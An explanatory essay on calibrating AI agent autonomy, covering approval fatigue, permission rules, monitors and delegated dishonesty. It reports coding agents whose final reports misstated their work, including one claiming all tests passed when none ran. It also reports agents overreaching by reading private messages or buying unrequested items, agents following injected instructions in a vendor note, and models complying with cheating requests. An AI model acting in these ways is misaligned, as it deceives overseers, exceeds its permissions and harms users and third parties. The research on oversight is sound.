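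The better argument for less caution is that most mistakes cost little to undo. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. If undoing a mistake costs $10 and the chance of one is 1%, the average loss is $0.10, so a $0.50 approval prompt costs more than it saves. A user who approves every reversible edit may be more cautious than they need to be. But the 0.8% relies on Claude's own classification of the calls, and it includes actions such as emailing a customer, where a single mistake could be expensive.

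Too much caution can also stop a task from succeeding. Participants in a study by Wu, Yang and colleagues withheld passport information in 54.0% of cases and Social Security numbers in 46.3%, though the study found that such data is often essential to the task. Some may have preferred to do those tasks themselves, which would be an informed choice.

Programmers' settings are a poor guide to what other people should choose, because programmers can test code by running it, while the keyboard seller has no way to test whether a reply to a buyer was wise. Anthropic expects trust to develop more slowly in fields such as law, medicine and finance, where checking an agent's work takes real effort. Participants in the data-sharing study did at least distinguish between kinds of task, choosing "always share" in 55.6% of cases involving entertainment and 22.2% of those involving finance.

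### Whether people have a risk tolerance to record

Even a user who understands every option may not have a stable attitude to risk. Psychologists and economists have tried to measure this attitude for decades, but their methods give conflicting results. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 358 measures from 579,114 people. It sorted the measures into three kinds and calculated how reliable each was and how closely results from measures of the same kind agreed.

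| Kind of measure | Example | Reliability | Agreement within the kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire about attitudes | "Are you generally a person who is willing to take risks?" | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Report of past behaviour | Number of alcoholic drinks in the last week | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Task with uncertain rewards | Choosing between lotteries | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that isn't due to random error. For lotteries and similar tasks, it was only about a quarter. Agreement is a correlation, where 1 means two measures rank people identically and 0 means they are unrelated. Agreement between measures of different kinds was about 0.1 or less. By comparison, *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* cites 0.5 as the lowest acceptable agreement between two measures of the same thing, and 0.8 as evidence that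 one measure is consistent over time.

Random error alone doesn't explain the disagreement, since the measures' reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how well pairs of them agreed. The three kinds of measure may measure different things. Someone without a car can't report speeding, however reckless they are, and someone who is bad with numbers may choose a lottery by mistake. A person can also be bold in one part of life and careful in another.

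Clatterbuck and colleagues point to evidence that people nevertheless have something like a general attitude to risk. In a survey of about 22,000 Germans by Dohmen and colleagues, people's answers to a simple question about their willingness to take risks predicted their choices in experiments with real money. A single factor explained about 60% of the variation in individual risk attitudes. The results of Bagaïni and colleagues are compatible with this, since they also found that questionnaires agree with one another better than other measures do. People describe their attitudes to risk fairly consistently, but these descriptions only weakly predict what they will do in a particular case.

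This is a reason not to give an AI agent a single "risk tolerance" setting. A user might want the agent to haggle boldly over a keyboard but be very careful with their home address, and a setting in between would suit neither task. Separate rules for money, messages and personal data would serve the user better.

It also matters which of a user's preferences the agent follows. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish what people say they want, what their behaviour suggests they want, and what would best serve their deeper values. Someone might tell an agent to be careful with their files and then start every session in bypass mode. This suggests they accept the risk, but they may just have been tired of clicking through approval prompts. An explicit instruction is at least something the user meant to say, though it may not reflect their deeper values either.

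Some apparent inconsistency is reasonable. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed described having three hours to deliver some work and reading nothing the agent produced. Interruptions are more disruptive near a deadline, so a person should accept fewer of them then, even if their attitude to risk hasn't changed. It would be a mistake to treat this person's choice that afternoon as their preference for every other day.

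### Learning the setting from past choices

If people choose badly in advance, an agent could instead infer what they want from the actions they allow. Wu, Yang and colleagues built such a system from the answers in their study. It gives a language model the user's past decisions, age range, education and attitudes to privacy. A second program finds people who made similar choices and gives the model their decisions. The model then predicts whether the user would share a certain piece of data and gives a confidence level for each prediction.

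The researchers had the system predict 7,563 decisions by 181 participants, always on questions it hadn't seen. It was right 85.1% of the time. Participants had agreed to share in 69.3% of these decisions, so a program that always said yes would have scored 69.3%. But in every 100 requests, that program would have made 31 unwanted disclosures, compared with about five for the researchers' system. The system would also have refused about ten requests that the user would have allowed.

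The system can be more accurate if it leaves harder decisions to the user. With a stricter confidence threshold, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it decided only 25.9% of the requests. Out of every 100 requests, it would decide about 26, get one or two of those wrong, and leave the other 74 to the user. It also needs some history, because with no past decisions it was right only 66.9% of the time, slightly worse than always saying yes. With answers to one to four earlier questions, its accuracy rose to 77.7%.

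The system was most accurate where mistakes matter least, predicting every decision about fitness goals correctly but only 59.1% of those about payment details. It would have withheld payment details in 87.5% of the cases where the user was willing to share them, so an agent that relied on it would often have failed to buy anything. Accuracy also varied widely between users, averaging 69.7% for the fifth whom the system predicted worst.

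The 85.1% also leaves out the decisions that matter most for an autonomy setting. Wu, Yang and colleagues tested the system only on answers of "always share" and "never share". On average, participants gave such answers in 44.5% of cases, and in the rest they wanted the assistant to ask again next time. The researchers didn't test whether the system can tell when a user wants to be asked. Salerno and colleagues mention a similar result from an experiment by Yan, whose participants set most of their standing rules to "ask".

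Accuracy here also means agreement with the user, even when the user is wrong. Most participants overshared at least sometimes, and a system that copies their choices will overshare for them. If the keyboard seller approves every delayed payment because they think buyers almost always pay, a system that learns from those approvals will accept delayed payments without asking. The seller will then no longer see the occasional prompt that might have made them reconsider.

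Real approvals may be even less informative than answers in a study. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals can come from habit, fatigue or a deadline, so a tool shouldn't treat them as proof that the user wants the same decision in future. The coding agent Hedwig (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) could make this mistake because it uses past approvals, refusals and corrections to estimate whether the user would want to review an action. In the version its designers tested, a user who had approved at least 90% of actions automatically got fewer check-ins. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, so the typical user would reach that threshold whether or not they had read the prompts.

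The designers' test couldn't reveal this problem, because it used invented developers whose decisions always reflected their preferences. They gave Hedwig a history of 20 decisions by either a cautious or a permissive developer, then had it carry out two small programming tasks with 11 changes between them. For the cautious developer, another language model judged that four changes needed review. Hedwig asked about all four and two others. Claude Code, given the same preferences in written instructions, asked about only two of the four. For the permissive developer, no change needed review, but Hedwig asked four times and Claude Code never did.

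Claude Code's misses point to another problem, since an agent can have information about what its user wants and still not act on it. *TellOnce* (2026) tested whether six models followed users' preferences about how coding agents should work. The agents satisfied 31.6% of the applicable preferences when given none in writing and 55.0% when given the complete list. Hedwig doesn't depend on the model's compliance, because ordinary software scores each proposed action without showing the model the score.

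Learning from a user's past choices seems most useful for suggesting settings. After the seller has approved twenty replies about the keyboard's condition, the agent could propose a rule that allows such replies, and show what else the rule would cover and how often similar replies have caused trouble for other users. A refusal is better evidence of what the user wants than an approval, because few people refuse out of habit. So the agent could become more cautious after a refusal without asking, but wait for a clear yes before becoming less cautious.

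## Do approval prompts and user-written rules stop harmful actions?

Waiting for a clear yes protects users only if they read the question. The earlier rule for when an agent should ask assumed a perfectly attentive user, but real people miss some harmful actions. Let *q* be the chance that a person stops a harmful action when asked. A prompt then prevents an average loss of *q* × *p* × *L*, so the agent should ask when

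*q* × *p* × *L* > *c*.

The keyboard seller faces a 1% chance of losing $500, and each prompt takes $0.50 worth of their time and attention. The table shows what a prompt is worth to them at four levels of attention. The three lower levels come from an experiment with a coding agent.

| Chance of stopping a harmful action (*q*) | Average loss a prompt prevents | Smallest loss worth asking about, if the chance is 1% |
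|---|---|---|
| 100% | $5.00 | $50 |
| 17% | $0.85 | About $294 |
| 13.6% | $0.68 | About $368 |
| 5% | $0.25 | $1,000 |

At 13.6% the prompt barely pays for itself, and at 5% the seller would be better off without it. But turning the prompts off saves an inattentive user only $0.50 and leaves them with the whole $5 risk, so a low *q* is mainly a reason to look for other protection.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

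Anthropic ran the experiment before it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a custom test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

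The testers refused the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions (13.6%). Auto mode's reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. It let through only six that testers had refused.

The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%. Requiring a person's approval for every command auto mode allowed would therefore have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. A reviewer as good as auto mode would cut the keyboard seller's average loss from $5 to $0.55, and adding an approval prompt would save them about three cents more.

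The testers also refused dangerous commands less often as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous command. If only some testers reached 50 prompts, they may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

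A detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate, since a reviewer that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. Anthropic doesn't report a false-alarm rate for this experiment, either for the testers or for auto mode. Auto mode probably wasn't blocking indiscriminately, since it had a low false-alarm rate in the company's earlier test, but that test used different actions and an older version. The dangerous commands in this experiment were also unambiguous. When Ji and colleagues gave auto mode deliberately ambiguous requests, it missed most of the unsafe actions.

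The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have paid less attention than they would at work, but they also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. The company was also testing its own product against the alternative it wanted to replace. These are good reasons to doubt the exact figure, but real users could catch four times as much as the testers did and still catch much less than auto mode.

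### Evidence from real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 meant something like overwriting a scratch file, 7 meant deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

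Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level.

But people chose their own mode, and those who turned on auto mode may have been doing safer work or writing clearer instructions. The comparison also leaves out how often the safety systems flagged each kind of session. If they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious unrequested harm would have occurred in at least 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, which would reverse the result. Auto mode sessions can run longer without a break, so they may well contain more to flag. The result fits the experiment, but on its own it is weak evidence that switching modes reduces harm.

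Users' ordinary answers are even harder to interpret. They refuse only 3% of Claude Code's approval prompts, which could reflect inattention or the fact that most prompts concern safe commands. If one command in a hundred were harmful, a user who made no mistakes would approve 99% of commands. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they don't click "yes" to everything. This difference suggests that people read plans more carefully than prompts. But they can reject a plan because they want a different design, so the difference doesn't suggest that they would notice a danger in either.

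### Why people stop looking

Approval fatigue is the decline in a person's attention as they answer many prompts. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity, an AI search company that also makes agents, regard it as a core weakness of asking users to approve every action.

The problem is older than AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier research. Few phone users noticed or understood the permissions that apps requested during installation, and people tended to accept consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate. How well browser security warnings worked depended strongly on their design, so better prompts might raise *q*.

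Agents' mistakes can be hard to notice because they often look like finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a "silent defect", meaning it passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. Participants found and fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a result, even though the researchers had told them that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

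They also rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

Seeing the agent fail made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. In other tasks, the checks failed and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after such a failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group contained only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Bugs in a practice task are also different from harmful actions, but participants had to judge plausible work without an alarm, much as users do at an approval prompt.

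Warnings often fail to make people notice that an agent has been manipulated. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people everyday and professional tasks with agents that an attacker had secretly manipulated. Only 8.6% of those who saw a warning at the start noticed anything unusual, compared with 20% of those who saw a reminder beside every response and 25% of those who got an alert that interrupted their work when the agent produced something suspicious. People are unlikely to refuse a dangerous action if they haven't noticed the danger, but these figures measure only noticing, so they aren't estimates of *q*.

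### What happened when people wrote their own rules

Standing rules could avoid the problem of attention, because a user who marks a class of actions "never" doesn't have to catch them later. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 Americans who didn't work in software. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of sorting email, getting to the airport and finishing travel plans. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, and seven were overreach, such as reading the user's private messages.

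The participants worked under one of three designs:

- **Approve everything:** 34 people allowed or refused each of the 18 actions.
- **Automated review:** a model had allowed eight necessary actions in advance, and 44 people decided on the other ten, which included all seven cases of overreach.
- **Own rules:** 35 people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

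People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach. Automated review with prompts blocked 53.9%, and people's own rules blocked about 40%. After adjusting for the particular actions and their order, Yan estimated that the rules blocked 20 percentage points less than approving every action did (95% confidence interval, 8 to 32 points). The 14.5-point gap between rules and automated review was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups let most of the necessary actions through.

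The rules failed mainly because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Of the 140 rules participants wrote, 114 were "ask" rules, 16 were "never" and ten were "allow". Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories. As a result, 199 of the 245 attempts at overreach went to the user as prompts, and users approved 133 of them. Only 15 attempts ran automatically under "allow" rules.

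The same prompt got a different response depending on the design. The table shows how often people approved each overreach action when asked.

| Overreach action | Approve everything | Automated review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
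| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Part of the difference arises because people who had chosen "never" got no prompt, so those who saw prompts were probably more permissive. But this can't explain all of it, because 60% of all overreach still got through under the rules, even counting the actions that "never" rules blocked. If the rule-writers had approved only 40% of their prompts, as the first group did, they would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, slightly more than that group.

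Yan didn't ask participants why they approved so much. Perhaps writing a rule made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, or perhaps they took a prompt as a sign that the assistant was following their instructions.

### Was every approval a mistake?

An action can go beyond the task and still be welcome. Many people would be happy for an assistant to call the airport, and someone who approves $12 of travel insurance may want it. Yan accepts this and distinguishes whether the task required an action from whether the person wanted it. The blocking rates are based only on whether the task required the action.

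Some approvals look like mistakes by the users' own standards. Before the simulated day, participants had said what an assistant should do in similar situations, such as when it is about to read their private messages without being asked. In 56 cases, a participant had answered "never", later wrote an "ask" rule that covered the action, and then got a prompt about it. Participants approved 24 of these prompts. A few may have had a good reason to change their minds, but probably not all of them did.

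The experiment has other weaknesses. It took about 11 minutes, and nobody's real money or messages were at stake. The four categories were broad, so an "allow" or "never" rule for spending would have treated the airport ride and the lounge pass alike. People might write firmer rules if they could set a price limit or name a recipient. Yan at first assigned people to the three designs at random, but later recruited more for the rules group alone. Without these later recruits, the rules looked slightly worse, with a gap of 25 points, but the rules group then had only 16 people.

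People had other reasons besides broad categories for choosing "ask". All the assistant's attempts to read private information were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without stopping any useful work. Yet only ten of the 35 people chose "never", while 23 chose "ask" and two chose "allow". They couldn't know in advance what would come up that day, so keeping the decision open may have seemed prudent.

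For an inattentive user, though, the middle option, "ask", is often the wrong choice. Suppose an action is worth $3 to the user and again carries a 1% chance of losing $500. A perfectly attentive user should choose "ask", since it costs them only $0.50. A user who stops 13.6% of harmful actions pays the same $0.50 but still loses an average of $4.32, for a total of $4.82. That is more than the $3 the action is worth, so they should choose "never".

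The "never" rules in the study blocked all 31 attempts at overreach that they covered, but also 11 necessary actions. They would be less reliable outside a simulation, because a program has to determine which actions count as spending or deleting. Yan built one that uses a language model to read each tool's description, and checked it against 120 tools labeled by three people. Under a "never" rule, it failed to block 14% of the tools in the forbidden category and blocked 4% of the tools outside it. When the program passed uncertain cases to the user, these rates became 11% and 7%. A rule that names a particular tool avoids misclassification, but the user has to know what the tool does.

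Participants rated their sense of control highly under all three designs, and the ratings didn't differ reliably. Like the confident programmers who missed defects, they had little idea how well they were protected. A provider therefore can't judge a permission menu by asking users whether they feel in control.

### Asking less often

If people tire of prompts, the agent could prompt them only before the actions most likely to do harm. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions. Ten are risky, each with a 5% chance of losing $500, and the other 90 each have a 0.1% chance of losing the same amount. Without prompts, the average total loss is $295.

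If the agent asks about all 100 actions, attention might average 11%, halfway between the testers' early and late rates. The prompts would prevent about $32 of losses and cost $50. If it asks only about the ten risky actions, and attention stays at 17%, the prompts would prevent $42.50 of losses and cost $5, so fewer prompts would stop more harm. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) found the same pattern in a simulation, where adding prompts improved safety up to a point and then reduced it. No experiment has measured that point in real people, and the simulation's data covered only 125 coding-agent actions.

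Even with the ten prompts, the user in the example still loses more than $250 on average. The approach also requires someone to pick out the risky actions in advance. Yan's automated review sent the user all seven cases of overreach and only three necessary actions. Users still approved 46% of the overreach, slightly more than people who had to answer all 18 prompts did. The session may have been too short for fatigue to set in, but the result suggests that showing fewer prompts doesn't by itself make people read more carefully.

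If the reviewer had blocked those ten actions without asking, it would have stopped all the overreach, but the user would have had no ride to the airport.

Agents can also ask too rarely. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that carry out long tasks and let the user check only at the end, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. In a small preliminary study, people repeated a cycle of checking the work, finding the error, correcting it and having the agent redo what followed. The researchers built a model that places checks to minimise the expected time for all four steps, balancing time spent checking correct work against time spent redoing work when an error is found late.

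In a test with 48 people, 39 preferred the model's intermediate checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time with them. But the experiment measured errors and time, not harm. The approach depends on being able to redo the work, which is possible with a spreadsheet but not with an email that has been sent. The agent needs to ask before an irreversible action, even when checking then would be inefficient.

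### Showing the consequence

An approval prompt can be accurate and still leave out information the user needs. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Following instructions planted in a vendor's note, the agent copies raw invoices into a file called "report.csv", then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and file name both look fine, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's instruction.

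The researchers compared four ways of presenting such requests. They recruited 80 volunteers, 20 for each version, and had each person decide on 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt shows | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
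| The user's instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last version puts the original instruction at the top. It states the result of the action in one place, for example that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows, and links to the events that support this statement.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The consequence statement reduced unsafe approvals by eight points more than the log did, but with 20 people in each group, the true effect could be anything from a 20-point reduction to a four-point increase. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with either version.

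Better prompts take longer to read and make people refuse more safe actions, but they seem worth it when the stakes are high. When an action has a 1% chance of losing $500, replacing the short description with the consequence statement would prevent another $1.54 of losses per prompt. The extra 17 seconds of reading would cost about $0.14 at $30 an hour, and people would refuse about six more safe actions in every hundred. The better prompt therefore pays off unless a wrong refusal costs more than about $24.

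This calculation probably overstates the benefit of the better prompt, because half the requests in the experiment were unsafe. In Yan's simulated day, seven actions in 18 were overreach. People who see violations that often have good reason to stay alert. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a session that could include more than 50 routine prompts, and they caught far less. Ordinary use is closer to the testers' situation. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare. No study has shown whether a consequence statement still helps after a hundred harmless requests.

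Clearer displays can also make people overconfident. In three user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed errors when an agent's work appeared as a list of steps. A new display helped them find errors faster, but Hossain and colleagues note that it also made them more confident when they were wrong. Tang and Chen (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, found that human supervision helped agents avoid the tricks of manipulative websites, but supervisors had to work harder and sometimes focused so narrowly on one part of the screen that they missed others.

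Any program that can write a reliable consequence statement can also block the action. Hossain and colleagues tested this by having the monitor behind their prompt block actions without asking a person. Two small open models carried out unsafe actions in 43% and 48% of the attack runs without the monitor, and in 5% and 6% with it. The monitor also stopped a few legitimate tasks, reducing the number completed from 104 to 100 of 120 for one model and from 110 to 106 for the other. It had complete and trustworthy records, which real tools may not provide. When some records were missing, blocking every uncertain action reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed to 77%. The researchers suggest asking a person in uncertain cases instead, and telling them which evidence is missing.

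### Approving the plan

A user could approve the agent's whole plan once instead of each action. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than individual actions, so they seem to give plans real thought. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how much involving users in the plan helps. In the study, 248 people worked with an agent on six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation.

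People who took part in the planning and execution could repair weak plans and correct mistakes, but taking part didn't teach them when to trust the agent. He et al. think plausible plans misled people into trusting wrong results. Taking part also required more effort and lowered people's confidence in their own decisions, and in some tasks they made a good plan worse.

Even a sound plan leaves out some of what the agent will do. "Send the invoice to the accountant" is a sensible step, but the agent can attach the wrong file or choose the wrong address. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes the general point that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of an action.

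Agents also depart from their plans. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared plans with action logs in 2,646 real sessions with coding agents. On average, the agents dropped 27.7% of the steps they had announced. A typical plan had six steps and a typical session 59 actions, so most of what an agent did was too detailed to appear in any plan. A user who approved a plan hadn't approved departures from it, though these aren't necessarily bad. Developers were no more likely to correct an agent's code after it had departed from its plan.

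Users learn little about an agent's actions from its final report. Across 5,115 sessions, reports mentioned about 9% of the agents' actions. When an agent had strayed from its plan, its report tended to resemble the plan more than what it had done. In one report, the agent wrote that all tests had passed, though the log showed that it hadn't run any.

Plan approval is therefore most useful for checking that the agent has understood the task. To limit what the agent does next, the software has to turn the approved plan into rules and check each action against them. For example, if the user approves a plan to email one accountant, the software could allow messages to that address and ask before sending to any other.

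### Testing the user's attention

Providers could also measure *q* for each user by planting known errors, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes. The dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment was one such error. An agent could occasionally show a harmless imitation of a dangerous request and record whether the user refuses it. Users who approve most of these imitations could get an automated reviewer by default, with prompts only for very large losses.

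Feedback on missed errors might also improve people's attention. In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed before starting the next three. They fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. Practice may account for some of this improvement, since there was no comparison group that went without feedback. Participants' confidence hardly changed between rounds, and they were still almost as confident about the defects they missed as about those they fixed.

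Planted errors also add interruptions, and a user who has seen several may assume that the next alarming request is only a test. Employers can also undo the benefit by rewarding speed, so *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends removing productivity targets that discourage people from checking. A developer whose manager counts finished changes has a good reason to click "allow", even after learning what they tend to miss.

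## When other people bear the risk

A developer who clicks "allow" to finish sooner may be passing the risk to someone else, such as customers whose data the command could expose. Even a user who reads every prompt and knows exactly how often the agent fails may choose too much autonomy if the failures harm third parties, meaning anyone the agent affects who is neither its user nor its provider. This harm is an externality, and the user has little reason to consider it.

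### Splitting the loss

The rule for when an agent should ask used a single loss, *L*. It has two parts, the user's own loss and the loss to others:

*L* = *L*(user) + *L*(others)

Suppose the agent selling the keyboard sometimes attaches the wrong file to a reply, and the file contains bank details for the seller and their flatmates. If a dishonest buyer receives it, the seller loses $500 and the flatmates lose $4,500 between them. As before, the chance of harm is 1% per action, a prompt costs $0.50 and an inattentive seller stops only 5% of harmful actions.

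The prompt is still worth only $0.25 to the seller, which is less than the interruption costs. If we count everyone's losses, it is worth 0.05 × 0.01 × $5,000 = $2.50, five times its cost. A selfish seller therefore turns off a prompt that should stay on. On average, turning it off for 1,000 actions leaves the seller $250 better off and the flatmates $2,250 worse off.

The seller hasn't misjudged the odds, so better information wouldn't change their mind. Being more cautious about their own money would barely help either. The cautious user from the earlier comparison, with the squared risk function, would value this prompt at just under $0.50 and turn it off too.

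Most people do care about their flatmates, of course. Let *w* be how much the seller cares about a dollar that someone else loses, compared with a dollar of their own. They keep the prompt on when

*q* × *p* × [*L*(user) + *w* × *L*(others)] > *c*.

With these numbers, a seller would keep the prompt as long as *w* exceeds about 0.11, such as when they count a flatmate's dollar as worth only 12 cents of their own. But a person's *w* may not be fixed, and the design of a setting could make other people's losses easier to ignore.

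### What happened when people could set a dial

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them. Participants privately saw the results of ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so reporting a 2 as a 6 earned four extra cents. The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways.

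| How people made their reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule stating what to report for each number | About 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of example reports to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Someone who writes a rule has to state the lie, such as telling the machine to report a 6 whenever the die shows a 2, while someone who turns a dial towards profit only sets a goal and leaves the machine to work out how to reach it. In a second experiment, with 801 people, participants in the machine groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were close to those in the first experiment.

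Only 15% of participants looked honest, but probably not all of the rest meant to cheat. The dial had seven positions and only one was for full accuracy, so people turning it at random would have looked honest about 14% of the time. Some participants may also have assumed that every setting was acceptable because the researchers had supplied the dial. However, Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the size of the false reports instead of sorting people into categories, and changing the dial's labels made no real difference.

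This is a reason to worry about agent settings such as "bold seller". A user who would never write "tell buyers the keyboard works, even if it doesn't" might pick "bold seller" from a menu without asking how the agent gets its results. Turning off approval prompts is a little different, because the user isn't asking for anything dishonest and may only be accepting a higher chance of accidents. The die-roll experiments concern lying for gain, so they are better evidence about settings that change the agent's goals than about settings that change how often it asks for approval.

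People now mostly instruct agents in ordinary language. When 390 participants wrote such instructions for the die-roll task, about a quarter asked for some cheating, roughly as many as with written rules. They asked for no more cheating from machines than from people, but machines were much more likely to obey. Across this task and a similar one about tax, when people were told to cheat fully, they obeyed only about 25% to 40% of the time, although obeying paid better. Without added safeguards, three of the four language models in the die-roll task complied 98% of the time, and the fourth complied 79% of the time.

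Cheating in the tax task had a clear victim, the Red Cross. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, knowing that a 35% tax on it would go to the charity, which most of them strongly supported. Those instructing a machine intended to declare 82.9% of their income on average, compared with 85.0% for those instructing a person. The difference is small, but it would add up across a whole tax system.

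Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings to the models' instructions. An outright ban on the specific act, placed directly after the user's words, worked better than a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all long since overtaken, so the compliance rates are little evidence of how current agents behave. The results about people are more likely to still hold.

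### Tesla's driving profiles

For several years, Tesla owners have been able to choose how aggressively their cars drive around other people. They do this through profiles in Full Self-Driving (FSD), a system that steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises. FSD isn't a language-model agent, but its owners are choosing a level of risk that also affects strangers.

In October 2020 Tesla let some cars roll through all-way stops, where every driver must halt. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a car did this only if it was travelling below 5.6 mph, visibility was good, the roads had limits of 30 mph or less, and it detected no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. The driver also had to enable the feature in the profile settings. The Drive's *Tesla recalls 54000 cars with FSD Beta for rolling through stop signs* reported that the feature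 came with the profiles named "Average" and "Assertive".

Insurance Journal (2022) noted that the feature appeared to violate state laws, which require a complete stop. Tesla met the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), twice in January 2022. The day after the second meeting, Tesla decided to recall the 53,822 affected cars and disable the feature through a software update, though it knew of no crashes. The drivers had opted in, but they couldn't consent on behalf of the people crossing the junction.

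Tesla doesn't mention breaking any particular law in its newer profiles. 凤凰网's *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that version 14 of FSD, released in 2025, replaced the driver's own maximum-speed setting with five profiles, from "Sloth" to "Mad Max". Each profile determines the car's speed and how often it overtakes and changes lanes. Tesla introduced Mad Max in October 2025, promising "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than the next profile down, "Hurry", in release notes quoted in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*.

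Eight days later, *US agency acts over reports of Tesla 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode* (Shepardson, 2025) reported that NHTSA was asking Tesla for information. Some drivers had posted that cars in this mode could exceed the speed limit. According to Carrier Management (2025), the agency added that the person behind the wheel is fully responsible for obeying traffic laws.

NHTSA was already investigating traffic violations by about 2.9 million Teslas with FSD. But its December letter to the company, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), focuses on red lights, wrong-way driving, lane use and railway crossings, and doesn't mention speed profiles. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that the agency and Tesla had held a series of meetings about the violations by April. Tesla still offered the Mad Max profile in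 August. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) describes a petition about speeding near schools, which the agency began reviewing in October 2026. The petition covers about 1,000 driverless taxis, not profiles that owners choose.

Tesla removed the explicit option to break a traffic law within weeks of its first meeting with NHTSA about it, while the vaguer profile was still available ten months after the agency asked about it. The cases aren't quite equivalent, because rolling through a stop sign is always illegal, whereas a faster profile can stay within the speed limit. But a regulator will find it easier to ban a setting that names the violation, just as participants in the die-roll experiments found it harder to choose such a setting.

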